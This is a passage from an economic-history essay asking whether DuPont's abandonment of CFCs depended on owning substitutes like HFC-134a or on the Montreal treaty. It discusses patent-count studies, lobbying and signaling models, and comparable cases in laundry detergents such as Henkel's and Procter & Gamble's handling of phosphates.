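
Vogelsberg also recalled that some people at DuPont talked in these years of leaving this small business. Die Kälte says that withdrawal would have made commercial sense but that ethical concerns prevailed. That explanation suits DuPont, and Vogelsberg gave it more than a decade later. His recollection that managers discussed quitting is more credible, because it implies that they saw the investment as a gamble.

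### Counting patents before and after 1987

It takes more than one company's recollections to establish how much of the technology existed before the treaty. The best systematic evidence is a study by Eugenie Dugoua, an economist at the London School of Economics. It first appeared as a working paper, Dugoua (2021), and was published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025. Dugoua asked whether research on CFC substitutes grew more after the treaty than it would have without it.

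She began with 14 molecules that scientists and industry experts had named as the best candidates. Twelve came from the producers' joint environmental study of December 1988 and two from later histories. She collected all the names for each molecule (HCFC-22 has 39 others) and searched for them in the text of 2.6 million American patents granted between 1976 and 2000 and 1.8 million scientific articles. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one substitute. She dated patents by their application date, which is closer to when the work took place than the grant date.

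To estimate what would have happened without the treaty, she needed molecules that industry used in similar ways but that had nothing to do with ozone. She chose "hazardous air pollutants", a category in American law that includes benzene and formaldehyde. Her main method, known as difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group after an event with the change in the other over the same years. In slightly simplified notation, she estimates

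Count(m,t) = α + β·D(m)·Post(t) + λ(m) + λ(t) + γ(t)·X(m,t) + ε(m,t)

Count(m,t) is the number of patents or articles that mention molecule m in year t. D(m) equals 1 for a CFC substitute and 0 for a pollutant, and Post(t) equals 1 for years after 1987. The term λ(m) accounts for each molecule's usual level of interest, and λ(t) accounts for anything that affected all the molecules in a given year, such as a recession. X(m,t) describes the subject matter of the documents, which she measured with software that sorts texts by the words they use. The remaining terms are a constant and an error term. The coefficient β is the number of extra documents per substitute per year after the treaty.

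The estimated effect on patents, β, was about 21 more a year from 1988 to 1992, an increase of almost 400% over the average substitute's earlier 5.4 a year. Articles rose by about 13 a year from a base of 2.2, an increase that the working paper rounds to 500% and the later text puts at 576%. The difference between the groups becomes statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles. HFC-134a shows the change most clearly, going from about one patent a year before 1987 to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990.

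These percentages probably overstate the effect, because about 40% of the patents mention more than one molecule and the method counts many of them more than once. Dugoua therefore also treated all 14 substitutes as a single unit and compared it with a "synthetic control", a mixture of pollutants weighted to match the substitutes' record up to 1985. This safer estimate, which counts each patent once, is that the treaty years brought 84 extra patents and 49 extra articles a year, increases of about 135% and 177%.

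For the first method, Dugoua picked as controls the 28 pollutants whose trend before 1987 was closest to that of the substitutes. The two groups therefore move in parallel before the treaty partly because she chose the controls that way, so the similarity is weaker support for the comparison than it looks. The synthetic control passed a better test: when she built it using only the first part of the period before the treaty, it predicted the rest of that period well.

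### Two other explanations for the surge

Dugoua then tested whether firms had already made their discoveries and kept them secret until a market appeared. Patents were the main protection in this industry, because competitors could analyse a chemical and copy it. Several firms were working on the same molecules, so a firm with a secret process would have wanted to file first once the treaty made it valuable. If firms had been holding back discoveries, applications should have jumped within months of September 1987. Instead, monthly applications rose gradually for more than two years, and the rise looks similar for firms with and without earlier patents on substitutes.

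The test would miss know-how that a firm never meant to patent, such as the best way to run a reactor. Dugoua replies that producers could not have kept much secret, because they had to work with customers to prove that a compound suited their equipment. But her data show that in the weeks after the signing, DuPont and Allied, another American producer, applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily. She concludes that the two companies probably had a head start on some technologies. Most of their patents, however, came after 1989.

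The other possibility is that angry consumers, not the treaty, pushed firms into research. To test this, she used the 1,001 requests that companies had to file with the EPA before using a substitute, each for one substance in one application. Six of the 14 molecules had only industrial uses that the public never sees, such as large chillers or precision cleaning. Patents on almost all six also rose sharply after 1987. Patents on molecules with consumer uses rose more, but the difference disappeared once she controlled for subject matter.

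This comparison does not separate the treaty's effect from that of other events in the same years. Her estimates of the treaty's effect also include the national laws that carried it out and the stricter terms of 1990 and 1992. The period also includes the Ozone Trends Panel's report of March 1988 and DuPont's own announcement, neither of which affected the pollutants in the control group. A laboratory manager who started work on HFCs in the summer of 1988 may have been responding to any of these. But the panel's report would have raised a firm's expected sales of substitutes mainly by making stricter rules more likely, so it is hard to see the report as an alternative explanation to regulation.

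The study provides even less evidence about DuPont alone. It compares molecules, so it cannot show what DuPont would have done without the treaty. The surge included 566 firms, 87% of which had never patented on substitutes before, and these newcomers filed 43% of the patents. Such a rush would be expected if DuPont had been well ahead and everyone else was catching up. DuPont's own patenting increased gradually, which counts against this, but patent counts don't show how much of the crucial work came early. Many of the documents are only loosely related to refrigeration, and the most cited patent in the set is for an asthma spray that uses HFC-134a as its propellant. Dugoua also notes that DuPont's share price would be no help, since CFCs were such a small part of its revenue.

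### The case that the substitutes were ready

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2007) argues that the ozone treaty succeeded where the Kyoto climate treaty struggled because it was cheap for the United States, the country that mattered most. By the American government's estimates, the benefits were so much larger than the costs that the country would have gained by making the cuts alone. Sunstein credits American companies with leading the work on substitutes, and Dugoua quotes his claim that they "had already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives". She groups him with the economist Geoffrey Heal (2016) as writers who hold that substitutes already existed or that industry had made a breakthrough.

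There is a good case that DuPont had the substitute before the treaty. It restarted its research in 1986, a year before the signing. The American think tank C2ES (2015) refers to HFC production processes that firms developed and patented in response to Rowland and Molina's 1974 warning, and says that a few multinationals at first controlled the patents on making HFCs. In 1986 Glas forecast that substitutes were about five years away, and HFC-134a went on sale within that time. He would have been lucky to come so close by guessing. If a new chemical normally takes 15 to 20 years to develop, the quick arrival of HFC-134a also suggests that DuPont had done much of the work before the treaty was signed. On this reading, the company lacked only customers willing to pay, and the treaty supplied them.

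Sunstein's side has a strong case about the 1987 targets. Dugoua agrees that firms could make large cuts cheaply by recycling CFCs, using them more carefully or switching to compounds they already made. In 1988, for example, American regulators approved HCFC-22 for fast-food foam. The last cuts were the expensive ones, because refrigerators and car air conditioners needed new molecules. The 50% cut in the 1987 treaty did not require those last cuts, which depended on HFC-134a.

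Dugoua uses this to answer an older theoretical puzzle. In economist Scott Barrett's 1994 model, countries free-ride on one another's pollution cuts, so large agreements hold together only when cuts are cheap, which is when countries would have made most of them anyway. Barrett treats the cost of cutting as fixed, but Dugoua proposes that it falls in each period with the cuts countries made in the period before, because firms that have to cut also learn how. An agreement on easy cuts then makes harder ones affordable a few years later, and governments can agree to those. Diplomats could not agree on a ban in 1987, but by 1990 they could.

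The evidence suggests that DuPont did not have a substitute ready before the treaty. Glas's forecast was conditional on an incentive, and in 1986 the company was spending about $5 million a year to make it come true. The solvent replacement failed its safety test after the treaty. The old process patents were also a poor basis for controlling the new market. Under the 17-year term, an American patent granted between 1976 and 1980 would have expired between 1993 and 1997, around the time the ban on making CFCs took effect. DuPont needed the patents it filed from the late 1980s onward.

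### What DuPont could expect to own

In 1986 DuPont had a list of candidate substitutes, some old research and a better chance than most firms of turning those candidates into products. It had the largest research budget, plants in several countries, and refrigeration customers who, as Falkner points out, worked closely with their suppliers and tended to follow their advice on replacements for CFCs. Dugoua finds that firms with more patents on CFCs later filed more patents on the substitutes, which suggests that strength in the old market carried over into the new one. But ICI had similar advantages and reached HFC-134a at about the same time, and a DuPont spokeswoman told the Christian Science Monitor in August 1988 that it was "a very hot competitive race".

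DuPont committed itself to leaving the CFC business before it had a substitute to sell, so owning one cannot have made that restraint possible. Expecting to own one may have done so. Unlike ownership, that expectation depended on the treaty, because without limits on CFCs DuPont would have had little reason to finish developing HFC-134a. In March 1988 its main replacement still had years of safety tests ahead, which may be why the company could announce a goal but not a date. DuPont had the plants, the patents and the Suva brand by the mid-1990s, and looking only at that period gives the false impression that it gave up CFCs because it already owned their replacement.

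## When a firm gains from restricting its own product

Most companies oppose rules that limit their products, because such rules usually cost them money. But a rule also limits competitors, and a firm can gain if the rule hurts them more. The economist Felix Grey modeled this in *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection* (2017; final version in the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management*, 2018), with DuPont as his main example. The 2017 version quotes Joseph Glas on what it meant for DuPont that regulators were about to eliminate 70% of a $3 billion market: "there is tremendous market potential".

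### One clean firm and one dirty firm

Two identical firms make the same good with a dirty technology. Each first decides whether to spend a sum s on a clean technology. Both then lobby the government, which sets a tax t on every unit made with the dirty technology. Finally, the firms produce and sell. The clean technology removes the pollution without changing running costs, so its only commercial benefit is avoiding the tax.

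Grey works backwards from the last step, because a firm deciding whether to invest will think ahead to what it could earn. In the simplest version, customers buy exactly 1 unit in total at any price, and making x units costs a firm x²/4. One more unit then costs about x/2. Both firms take the market price p as given and expand until an extra unit costs as much as it brings in, which is p for the clean firm and p − t for the dirty one:

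clean firm's output = 2p

dirty firm's output = 2(p − t)

The two outputs must add up to 1, so p = 0.25 + t/2. The clean firm therefore makes 0.5 + t and the dirty firm 0.5 − t. After costs, each firm keeps a quarter of the square of its output:

clean firm's profit = (0.5 + t)²/4

dirty firm's profit = (0.5 − t)²/4

Without a tax, each firm sells half the market and earns 0.0625. With a tax of 0.3, the clean firm sells 0.8 and earns 0.16, while the dirty firm sells 0.2 and earns 0.01. If both firms are dirty, the tax doesn't change their profits, because customers have to buy and both firms raise their prices by the full tax. If both are clean, neither pays it. The outcomes at a tax of 0.3 are:

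| Choices | One firm earns | The other earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay dirty | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| One goes clean | 0.16 − s | 0.01 |
| Both go clean | 0.0625 − s | 0.0625 − s |

A firm whose rival stays dirty can raise its profit from 0.0625 to 0.16 by going clean, so it will invest if s is below 0.0975. A firm whose rival has already gone clean can raise its profit from 0.01 to 0.0625, so it will invest if s is below 0.0525. Exactly one firm invests when s is between 0.0525 and 0.0975. With no tax, neither firm invests, however small s is, because going clean would cost s and leave the firm's earnings at 0.0625.

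Grey points out that the firm that goes clean needs no head start, since the two firms start out identical and one still ends up supporting the tax while the other opposes it. So DuPont could have had a commercial reason to want controls even if it had no technical lead over ICI in 1986.

When the investment is cheap, both firms make it and both end up worse off. If s is 0.04, each firm earns 0.0225, compared with the 0.0625 each would have earned if both had stayed dirty. Neither gains by going back, because a firm that returned to the dirty technology alone would earn only 0.01. The restraint is therefore commercially stable, though neither firm profits from it. This counts against the strong claim, because the tax and the rival's choice are enough to keep each firm from switching back. A defender of the claim could reply that each firm does own its clean technology, but owning it only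 spares the firm a larger loss.

### What lobbying adds

The government in Grey's model cares about public welfare and political contributions, and it gives contributions a weight λ. If λ is zero, the government sets the tax equal to the damage each dirty unit does, which economists call a Pigouvian tax. The tax of 0.3 above assumes damage of 0.3 per unit.

The two firms' combined profit is 0.125 + t²/2, which rises with the tax t. The clean firm therefore gains more from a higher tax than the dirty firm loses, and it is willing to pay more to get one than the dirty firm is to prevent it. In equilibrium the tax is 0.3/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.25, the tax is 0.4, and exactly one firm invests when s is between about 0.060 and 0.111.

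Suppose s is 0.10. Without lobbying, a firm that invested would keep 0.06, slightly less than it earns by staying dirty. With lobbying, it earns 0.2025, pays about 0.029 in contributions and 0.10 for the technology, and keeps about 0.074. The firm invests only because it can lobby, and without that investment the government would not get a cleaner industry. This is Grey's main result, and he also shows that society gains whenever lobbying leads a firm to invest in this way.

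But the effect is small at realistic values. Grey cites an estimate that the weight on contributions in American trade policy is about 0.02. At that value, the highest cost at which a firm would invest rises only from 0.0975 to about 0.0983. Political contributions are therefore unlikely to decide whether a company like DuPont switches to a clean technology, and the tax itself makes nearly all the difference.

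### Why most polluters still oppose the rules

Grey admits that his model often predicts badly, because polluting industries are usually united against regulation. He suggests three possible reasons. One is that firms collude in politics. Much corporate lobbying goes through trade associations, which work by consensus, and lobbyists are reluctant to break ranks. DuPont, for example, waited for the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to change its policy before changing its own in 1986. Firms have most to gain from collusion when the clean technology is cheap, because without collusion they would all invest in it and all be worse off.

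Grey also points to uncertainty about policy. A clean firm needs the tax to last, and newly elected governments often cancel their predecessors' measures. DuPont stopped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when a new administration lost interest in the ozone layer. Finally, Grey suggests that the likely winners may be small firms or newcomers without the cash or contacts to outbid established companies, which was not a problem for DuPont, the largest producer.

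The model fits DuPont less well in other ways. Grey treats DuPont as the one clean firm among about five, but ICI reached HFC-134a at about the same time. In the model, a firm invests, lobbies and then gets its rule. Grey writes that DuPont had already made some investments in cleaner technology, but in 1986 it was spending only about $5 million a year on substitutes, and its large investments came after the treaty. A firm that waits for the rule before making its large investments risks less money on a rule that may never come, but its rivals can see the same rule and invest too, so it has less reason to expect the market to itself.

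### Raising rivals' costs

Grey's clean firm is using an old strategy. Salop and Scheffman (1983) described it in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a paper on competition law for the Federal Trade Commission. They compared it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its smaller rivals go out of business, in exchange for uncertain profits later. If the large firm can raise its rivals' costs instead, they cut their output at once, and the large firm can raise its price or take their customers even if none of them closes. A product standard that everyone must meet can shut out rivals while costing the large firm almost nothing. Such a strategy can also be hard to reverse, which makes the threat more credible.

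The strategy pays if it raises the market price by more than it raises the large firm's average cost. Suppose a safety standard adds 3 to the small firms' cost per unit and 1 to the large firm's. If customers buy the same amount at any price and the large firm keeps its output steady, the price rises by 3 and the large firm gains 2 on each unit. If customers would leave at the slightest increase, the price cannot rise and the large firm loses 1 on each unit.

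The timber company Weyerhaeuser gained from rules that also restricted its own business. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations to protect the northern spotted owl restricted logging in the Pacific Northwest. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Weyerhaeuser had limited logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, while the restrictions closed more than five million acres of federal forest. Lumber prices soared, and the company's quarterly profit rose 81% to $86.6 million.

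Whether DuPont gained from the treaty depended on how its cost of moving to substitutes compared with its competitors' costs. The treaty was hardest on small CFC producers that could not afford the new plants, and it probably did little to raise ICI's costs relative to DuPont's. It did impose limits on European producers, which the American aerosol ban had not done.

### Asking for a rule and stopping before one exists

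Asking for a rule is different from ceasing to sell a hazardous product, though the two are easily confused. Grey's model does not separate them because its firms sell only once, after the government has set the tax, so a clean firm never competes with an untaxed dirty one. In practice, firms often ask for rules while they keep selling the product. In Grey's other main example, an open letter of May 2015, Europe's six largest oil and gas companies called for a carbon price, which would have moved customers from coal to gas, but they kept selling oil and gas.

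The public-policy scholar Thomas Lyon draws the same distinction in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*. He argues that firms that seek regulation to protect themselves from competition do so by having the state raise their rivals' costs, and he finds it puzzling that firms would voluntarily raise their own.

Invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose that a firm earns 10 from a hazardous product. If it stops selling the product and no rule follows, rivals take most of its customers and it earns 1. If it stops and a rule follows, its substitute earns 30. Suppose also that there will be no rule unless the firm stops first, and call the chance that a rule then follows p. Stopping early pays if

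30p + 1(1 − p) > 10

which means that p must be more than 9/29, or about 31%.

Now suppose the hazardous product earns 100 and everything else stays the same. Even if a rule were certain to follow, the firm would be giving up 100 for 30. It would do better to keep selling and oppose the rule, although it owns the substitute.

The calculation changes again if the rule may come whether or not the firm stops. A firm that keeps selling the hazardous product earns 10 if no rule comes and 30 from its substitute if one does. If the chance of a rule is 20%, waiting earns 14 on average, and stopping early pays only if it raises that chance above 13/29, about 45%. If stopping does not affect the chance, it never pays. A firm in that position does best to develop the substitute, ask for the rule and go on selling the hazardous product until the rule arrives.

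That is close to what DuPont did. It asked for a worldwide limit in 1986 and announced a phaseout in 1988, but it kept selling CFCs until the end of 1995, when American law required producers to stop. It never took the risk in the example, where a firm gives up its sales while its rivals keep theirs. Its plan to stop a year before the law required would have come closest, but its American competitors would have had to stop a year later anyway. DuPont's record is therefore good evidence that a firm may ask for a rule on its own product, but it is little evidence of whether a firm would stop without one.

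### Stopping early as a signal

A firm may also stop early to persuade a government that a rule is affordable. The economist Vincenzo Denicolò models this in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (2008), and names DuPont as a company that called for stricter regulation. In the model, the government does not know how much a cleaner technology would cost and will regulate only if it thinks the cost is low. Both firms in the industry know the cost, and one can use the clean technology more cheaply than the other.

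The more efficient firm gains from regulation whether the cost is low or high, so the government learns nothing when the firm says that the cost is low. But adopting the clean technology before it has to lowers the firm's profits, and lowers them more if the cost is high. Under some conditions, the firm would find early adoption worthwhile only if the cost is low. The government can then infer that the cost is low, and it regulates.

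In Denicolò's model, a firm adopts the clean technology early to help bring about a rule. If the government does not regulate, the firm goes back to the dirty technology in the next period, because it is cheaper and the firm has nothing more to gain from the signal. Denicolò also finds that firms may go clean early even when the rule is not worth having, so a government that always treated early restraint as proof that a rule was worthwhile would sometimes be wrong.

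DuPont's 1988 announcement was a weak signal by this standard. The company gave up little at the time by setting a goal for the turn of the century, and a firm with expensive substitutes could have announced the same goal. The announcement may still have impressed governments because it came from the company that knew the market best, but the government in Denicolò's model would ignore such a statement.

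### Four conditions for restraint that lasts

Once a rule is in force, a firm with a substitute has a reason to defend it. In the example with the smaller hazardous business, repeal would send customers back to the cheaper product, and the firm's profit would fall from 30 to 10 if it returned to the old business or to 1 if it did not. A firm with no substitute would earn nothing under the rule and 10 without it, so it would want the rule repealed. This is the most plausible way for owning a substitute to make restraint last, since ownership does not stop a firm from returning to the hazardous product when the law allows it.

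Judging by the models and the invented numbers, this kind of restraint requires four conditions, and DuPont met some better than others.

**The rule has to stop leakage.** In Grey's example, the price rises from 0.25 to 0.40 when the tax is 0.3. If a supplier outside the rule could sell unlimited amounts at 0.25, the clean firm could not charge more than that. It would earn 0.0625, as before, and get no return on the s it spent. DuPont met this condition largely through the Montreal treaty, whose trade measures discouraged production in countries outside it, and through American law from 1990. When DuPont announced its decision in March 1988, however, the treaty would still have let producers make half as much as in 1986.

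**Rivals must not be able to eliminate the firm's gain by making the same switch.** If both of Grey's firms go clean, neither gains sales from the other and both are worse off by s. DuPont met this condition only in part, because the cost of the new plants kept out small producers but not ICI. In 1988 DuPont could reasonably hope for a large share of the new market, but not all of it.

A firm must meet this condition to want a rule, but not to stay clean once the rule exists. The two firms that both go clean at a cost of 0.04 stay clean even though each has copied the other. They would have been better off without the tax, so neither had reason to ask for it.

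**Customers have to keep buying at the higher price.** Grey finds, as do Salop and Scheffman, that the strategy works best when customers buy nearly as much after the price rises. In Grey's more general version, total demand is 1 − bp, so customers cut back more as the price rises when b is larger. A tax of 0.3 raises the clean firm's profit, before it pays for the technology, by 0.0975 when b is 0 and by about 0.069 when b is 0.75. DuPont's refrigeration customers fitted this condition well because the refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, but its aerosol customers did not, as the loss of that market in the 1970s had shown.

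**The stake in the old product has to be small compared with what the substitute will earn**, as the change from 10 to 100 shows. CFCs were a tiny part of DuPont's revenue, but a product with a tiny share of revenue can still earn more than its replacement. DuPont's low margins on CFCs are better evidence that its stake was small. The exception was the solvent CFC-113, which was profitable but which DuPont also gave up. That does not refute the profit explanation, since DuPont could not easily have supported a ban on its least profitable CFCs and an exemption for its most profitable one. But it does mean that the phaseout cost DuPont more than its average margin suggests.

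The conditions may be necessary for a firm to support a rule on its own product, but they do not guarantee it. DuPont's European rivals could also hope to sell substitutes, yet they opposed strict limits in 1986, when they did not face the rules that DuPont feared the United States would impose alone.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Firms that profit from a rule are seldom the only people who want it. Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, gave this alliance its best-known name in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle 1983). He had gone to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations and was surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly ones. Some worried that he would succeed in getting rid of them. Yandle compared such firms to bootleggers, who sold illegal liquor. Baptists supported laws that closed bars and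 liquor stores on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported the same laws because they closed their legal competitors.

Sixteen years later, Yandle argued that regulation lasts when both groups want it. The Baptists supply a moral argument that politicians can repeat in public, and the bootleggers supply money and persistence. In his view, neither group is enough alone, and the bootleggers can also rely on the Baptists to check that the authorities enforce the rule. Maxwell and Briscoe similarly call the alliance between DuPont and environmental groups a coalition of "the green and the greedy". If Yandle is right, a substitute helps restraint last because the firm that owns it stands to profit from a restriction that already has moral supporters.

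The two groups want different things from the rule, however. Yandle noted that bootleggers care about its details. They would support a ban on Sunday sales but not on Sunday drinking, because they want to reduce competition, not drinking. A firm that holds a patent on a control technology will prefer a rule that requires that technology to one that limits pollution and lets every firm find the cheapest way to comply.

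Before the American clean air law of 1977, power plants could meet the limit on sulphur dioxide by burning low-sulphur coal from the western states. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal backed a requirement in the 1977 law that new plants install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, however clean their coal was. Most environmental groups supported it too. Adler writes in *Rent Seeking Behind the Green Curtain* that the expense of scrubbers kept older, dirtier plants running longer, which raised sulphur emissions in some regions.

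Adler, who in 1996 directed environmental studies at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes a similar charge about the CFC phaseout. He argues that DuPont was losing market share to foreign producers, and that the only substitutes it had found were impractical or much more expensive. He says a worldwide phaseout would force customers to buy substitutes that DuPont and other American firms had patented. He puts the cost to American consumers at up to $100 billion.

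Adler's account has weaknesses. DuPont's share of the world market was about 27% in 1985, slightly above its share in the mid-1970s, so it was not obviously losing ground. He also gives the cost of the phaseout without comparing it with the benefits, which the American government estimated to be much larger. Adler himself suggests that the CFC phaseout may have been a sensible response to an environmental problem even though special interests influenced it.

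Grey's example shows why the objection still matters. With a tax of 0.3 and one clean firm, customers pay 0.15 more in total than they would with no tax. Of that, 0.06 goes to the government as tax and 0.045 to the two firms as extra profit. The remaining 0.045 is waste, because one firm now makes most of the output at a higher cost per unit. Pollution falls by 0.8 units, worth 0.24 if each unit does damage of 0.3, and society gains even after paying for the clean technology.

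If each unit instead does damage of only 0.05 and the government, misled about the danger, still sets the tax at 0.3, the fall in pollution is worth 0.04, which is less than the waste. The clean firm earns the same profit as before because its gain depends on the tax and not on the hazard. Its support for a rule is therefore no evidence that the hazard is serious. Grey's finding that lobbying benefits society when it leads a firm to invest depends on the government knowing how much damage the pollution does.

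The evidence that CFCs were harmful came mainly from scientists who had nothing to sell, and DuPont had spent years disputing it. The treaty also avoided the worst feature of the scrubber law, because it limited CFCs according to how much they damaged ozone and did not require any particular replacement. It gave DuPont a market for its substitutes but left customers free to replace CFCs with something that no chemical company owned.

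## Other withdrawals, with and without a replacement to sell

DuPont gained its substitutes and came under a binding rule at almost the same time, so we can't tell from its record which of the two kept it out of the CFC business. Makers of laundry detergents and asthma inhalers faced similar choices, and several of them had only a substitute or only a rule. Some could have sold a safer product for years but kept selling the hazardous one. Others gave up an ingredient that was still legal, even though their competitors could buy the same replacement.

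### Henkel, Procter & Gamble and phosphates

For decades most laundry detergents contained sodium tripolyphosphate (STPP), a "builder", or ingredient that helps the cleaning agent work. STPP softens hard water by binding calcium and magnesium, and it keeps loosened dirt from settling back on the clothes. Köhler's assessment of European policy, *Detergent Phosphates*, finds that no other single chemical does all of this as well. But phosphate also feeds plants. When it reaches a lake through the sewers, algae can grow so much that the water runs short of oxygen and the fish suffocate. Ecologists call this eutrophication, and by the 1960s detergents were getting much of the blame for it.

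Henkel, the German company that makes Persil, set up an ecological research department in 1964, which first worked on phosphates. In 1973 it applied for a patent on Sasil, a synthetic zeolite (a mineral containing aluminium and silicon) that also captures calcium. Jones and Lubinski (2013), drawing on Henkel's archives in *Historical Origins of Environment Sustainability in the German Chemical Industry, 1950s-1980s*, report that Henkel's American competitor Procter & Gamble (P&G), the maker of Tide, filed a patent on a zeolite builder at the same time. The two companies used their similar substitutes very differently.

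Henkel introduced its first phosphate-free detergent, under the Dixan brand, in 1983. A phosphate-free Persil followed in Austria, the Netherlands and Switzerland in 1985 and in Germany in 1986, thirteen years after the patent application. The delay was partly technical, because zeolite does not capture magnesium or keep dirt suspended in the water, so the 1983 product combined it with a polycarboxylate. There was also a commercial reason. In 1973 Helmut Sihler, who chaired Henkel's central board of management, said publicly that customers might prefer a phosphate detergent because it cleaned better, although a phosphate-free one would be better for the environment.

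P&G argued that detergents were a minor source of phosphate and that towns should remove it at the sewage works. It used zeolite where the law required it and phosphates elsewhere, and it sometimes put phosphates back into a brand when public pressure eased. P&G did not remove phosphates from Tide until 1993, and it went on selling phosphate detergents in other parts of the world. Owning a substitute was not enough to make P&G give up phosphates or to keep it from going back to them.

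Jones and Lubinski explain the difference between the companies mainly by politics and publicity. Henkel's management board predicted in 1970 that environmental pressure would lead to regulations that "may threaten the survival of our company". At the end of 1972 the company's managers concluded that environmental protection should take priority over short-term sales and profits. Private records like these are better evidence of motive than advertisements, though Henkel kept phosphates in Persil for many years afterwards. In 1974 neighbours of its Düsseldorf plant started a campaign to protect the environment from Henkel, which ended in a public hearing. By the 1980s its managers had also found that a green reputation added value in a market that had stopped growing.

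It is less certain how free Henkel was to keep using phosphates in 1986. Jones and Lubinski write that its phosphate-free brands came before any legislation, but Johnson and Marcus (1996), in *Competitive Implications of Environmental Regulation*, a study of the detergent industry funded by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), mention strict local bans in parts of Germany. It is safer to say only that Germany had no national ban. In 1988 the whole German industry agreed to stop using phosphates, an agreement Köhler considers equivalent to a ban. Henkel's German rivals were therefore free to undercut it with phosphate detergents for about two years at most.

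In France, the only national rule on phosphates in detergents was an agreement between the government and the detergent makers, which covered matters such as labelling. They made it in January 1986 and renewed it in December 1989, according to a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. Johnson and Marcus report strict local bans in some French regions, but about 70% of French laundry detergents still contained phosphates in the early 1990s. Yet Grey, relying on a 1992 work by Scott Barrett, writes that Henkel gained market share in France as well as Germany during the 1980s, after it had invested in its phosphate-free detergent and lobbied for controls. He gives no figures. If he is right, Henkel's substitute won customers in a country where no national law stopped its rivals from selling the old product. The local bans may have helped, but the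 detergent probably also appealed to shoppers who thought phosphates were bad for the environment. DuPont's refrigerants had no such appeal, since few people choose a refrigerator by its refrigerant.

The restraint lasted, and Henkel's *Where tradition meets technology* (2026) still describes Persil as completely phosphate-free, forty years after the German change. For most of that time, though, the 1988 agreement protected Henkel from German competitors that might have gone back to phosphates.

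### Partial bans and the firms that paid for them

Connecticut, Indiana and New York passed the first American phosphate bans in the early 1970s. By 1995 about 17 states had one, covering roughly 42% of the population. A company selling nationwide had to make two versions of its detergents and change its distribution to keep each in the right states. Johnson and Marcus report that firms responded by removing phosphates from entire brands, even in states that allowed them. The bans therefore changed nearly all of the national market.

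In Japan, even narrower rules were enough. Two prefectures, Shiga and Ibaraki, banned phosphate detergents in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and Japanese firms then cut their use nationwide. By 1984, 98% of the detergent on sale was phosphate-free, although no national law required it. Johnson and Marcus do not suggest that any one company controlled the replacement. Giving up phosphates was probably cheaper in Japan than elsewhere, because its water is softer and needs less builder. By the early 1990s three companies held 95% of the market, and so few firms would have found it easy to switch together.

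The American aerosol ban had hurt DuPont by cutting demand at home while its European competitors kept their customers. Detergent makers had less to fear from such a partial rule, because washing machines, water and tastes in fragrance differ so much between regions that a foreign rival could not easily enter their market with the old product.

The companies that made the phosphates had no such protection. Two leading American producers, Olin and Occidental Chemical, left the market in 1991, taking 30% of the country's capacity with them. By 1992 only FMC still sold phosphates for home laundry in the United States, and it hoped to expand in Mexico. Phosphates remained legal and common in Latin America. These producers had no substitute to sell and, according to Johnson and Marcus, did not try to develop one. Köhler describes a similar decline in Europe, where many plants closed and Rhodia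 shut two of Britain's three STPP plants, cutting 300 jobs. The producers left because their customers had gone, not out of restraint. DuPont might have faced the same decline if it had sold CFCs and nothing to replace them.

A rule can also be too weak to help the owner of a substitute. In January 2000, France began taxing laundry detergents at 470 francs a tonne if they contained less than 5% STPP, a phosphate, and 570 francs if they contained more than 30%. The difference was a tenth of a franc per kilogram, which would have given a company selling phosphate-free detergent almost no advantage. Köhler doubts that any resulting change in sales would be detectable.

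The phosphate bans may not have been worthwhile. Köhler cites an estimate that detergents supplied about 10% of the phosphorus entering European waters, compared with 34% from livestock and 24% from human waste. Where sewage was the main source, detergents might have supplied as much as a quarter. He also cites a review that found no case in which limits on detergent phosphates had made a large difference to eutrophication. Modern sewage works can remove 95% or more of the phosphorus in waste water, whatever its origin, and the European Union required such treatment in sensitive areas under a 1991 directive. Sweden, which had already installed it, saw no need to restrict phosphates in detergents. Life-cycle studies found that zeolites and phosphates did roughly equal harm overall, partly because zeolites leave more sludge at the sewage works.

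P&G was therefore at least partly right about sewage treatment, although the argument served its interests. Its critics can point out that treatment plants take years to build and that detergent was the easiest source to control in the meantime. But Henkel's gain did not depend on which side was right.

### Ingredients that companies gave up without a ban

Detergent makers had faced another environmental problem before phosphates. In the late 1950s foam began to cover rivers in Europe and the United States because bacteria could not break down the main cleaning agent in detergents, a chemical with branched molecules. In 1961 West Germany passed a law requiring detergents to be at least 80% biodegradable from 1964. American legislators threatened to act, and in 1965 the American industry voluntarily switched to a biodegradable alternative. Europe's large manufacturers agreed to a similar switch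 two years later.

The American switch lasted. Thirty years later the replacement, linear alkylbenzene sulfonate, was still the most common cleaning agent, and companies moving away from it were choosing milder ingredients, some sugar-based. The detergent makers did not own the replacement. In 1991 two chemical suppliers, Vista and Monsanto, made the entire American supply, and any competitor could buy from them. That the switch lasted anyway counts against the strong claim, but not decisively, because the threat of a law remained and it is unclear whether going back would have saved much money. The old chemical was still common in Latin America in the mid-1990s, so firms there evidently still found it worth using.

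Nitrilotriacetic acid (NTA), a builder that P&G developed to replace phosphates and began using in 1966, is a better test. In 1970 researchers linked it to health risks. After the US Surgeon General's report suggested that it might cause cancer, American manufacturers agreed to stop using it in domestic production. Jones and Lubinski write that the authorities banned it, but Johnson and Marcus give a more detailed history, in which the EPA in 1980 rejected a citizens' petition for a ban. In 1986 New York became the only state to prohibit NTA, which stopped manufacturers from using it nationally because making a separate formula for one state would have been inefficient.

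By that account, American companies stayed away from NTA for about fifteen years without a law against it. They had a reason to go back to it, because NTA could largely replace phosphates, which a growing number of states prohibited from the early 1970s. Instead, the companies returned to phosphates where they could, accepting the older environmental hazard to avoid a possible risk of cancer. They bought phosphates from suppliers such as Olin, so their restraint did not depend on owning the replacement.

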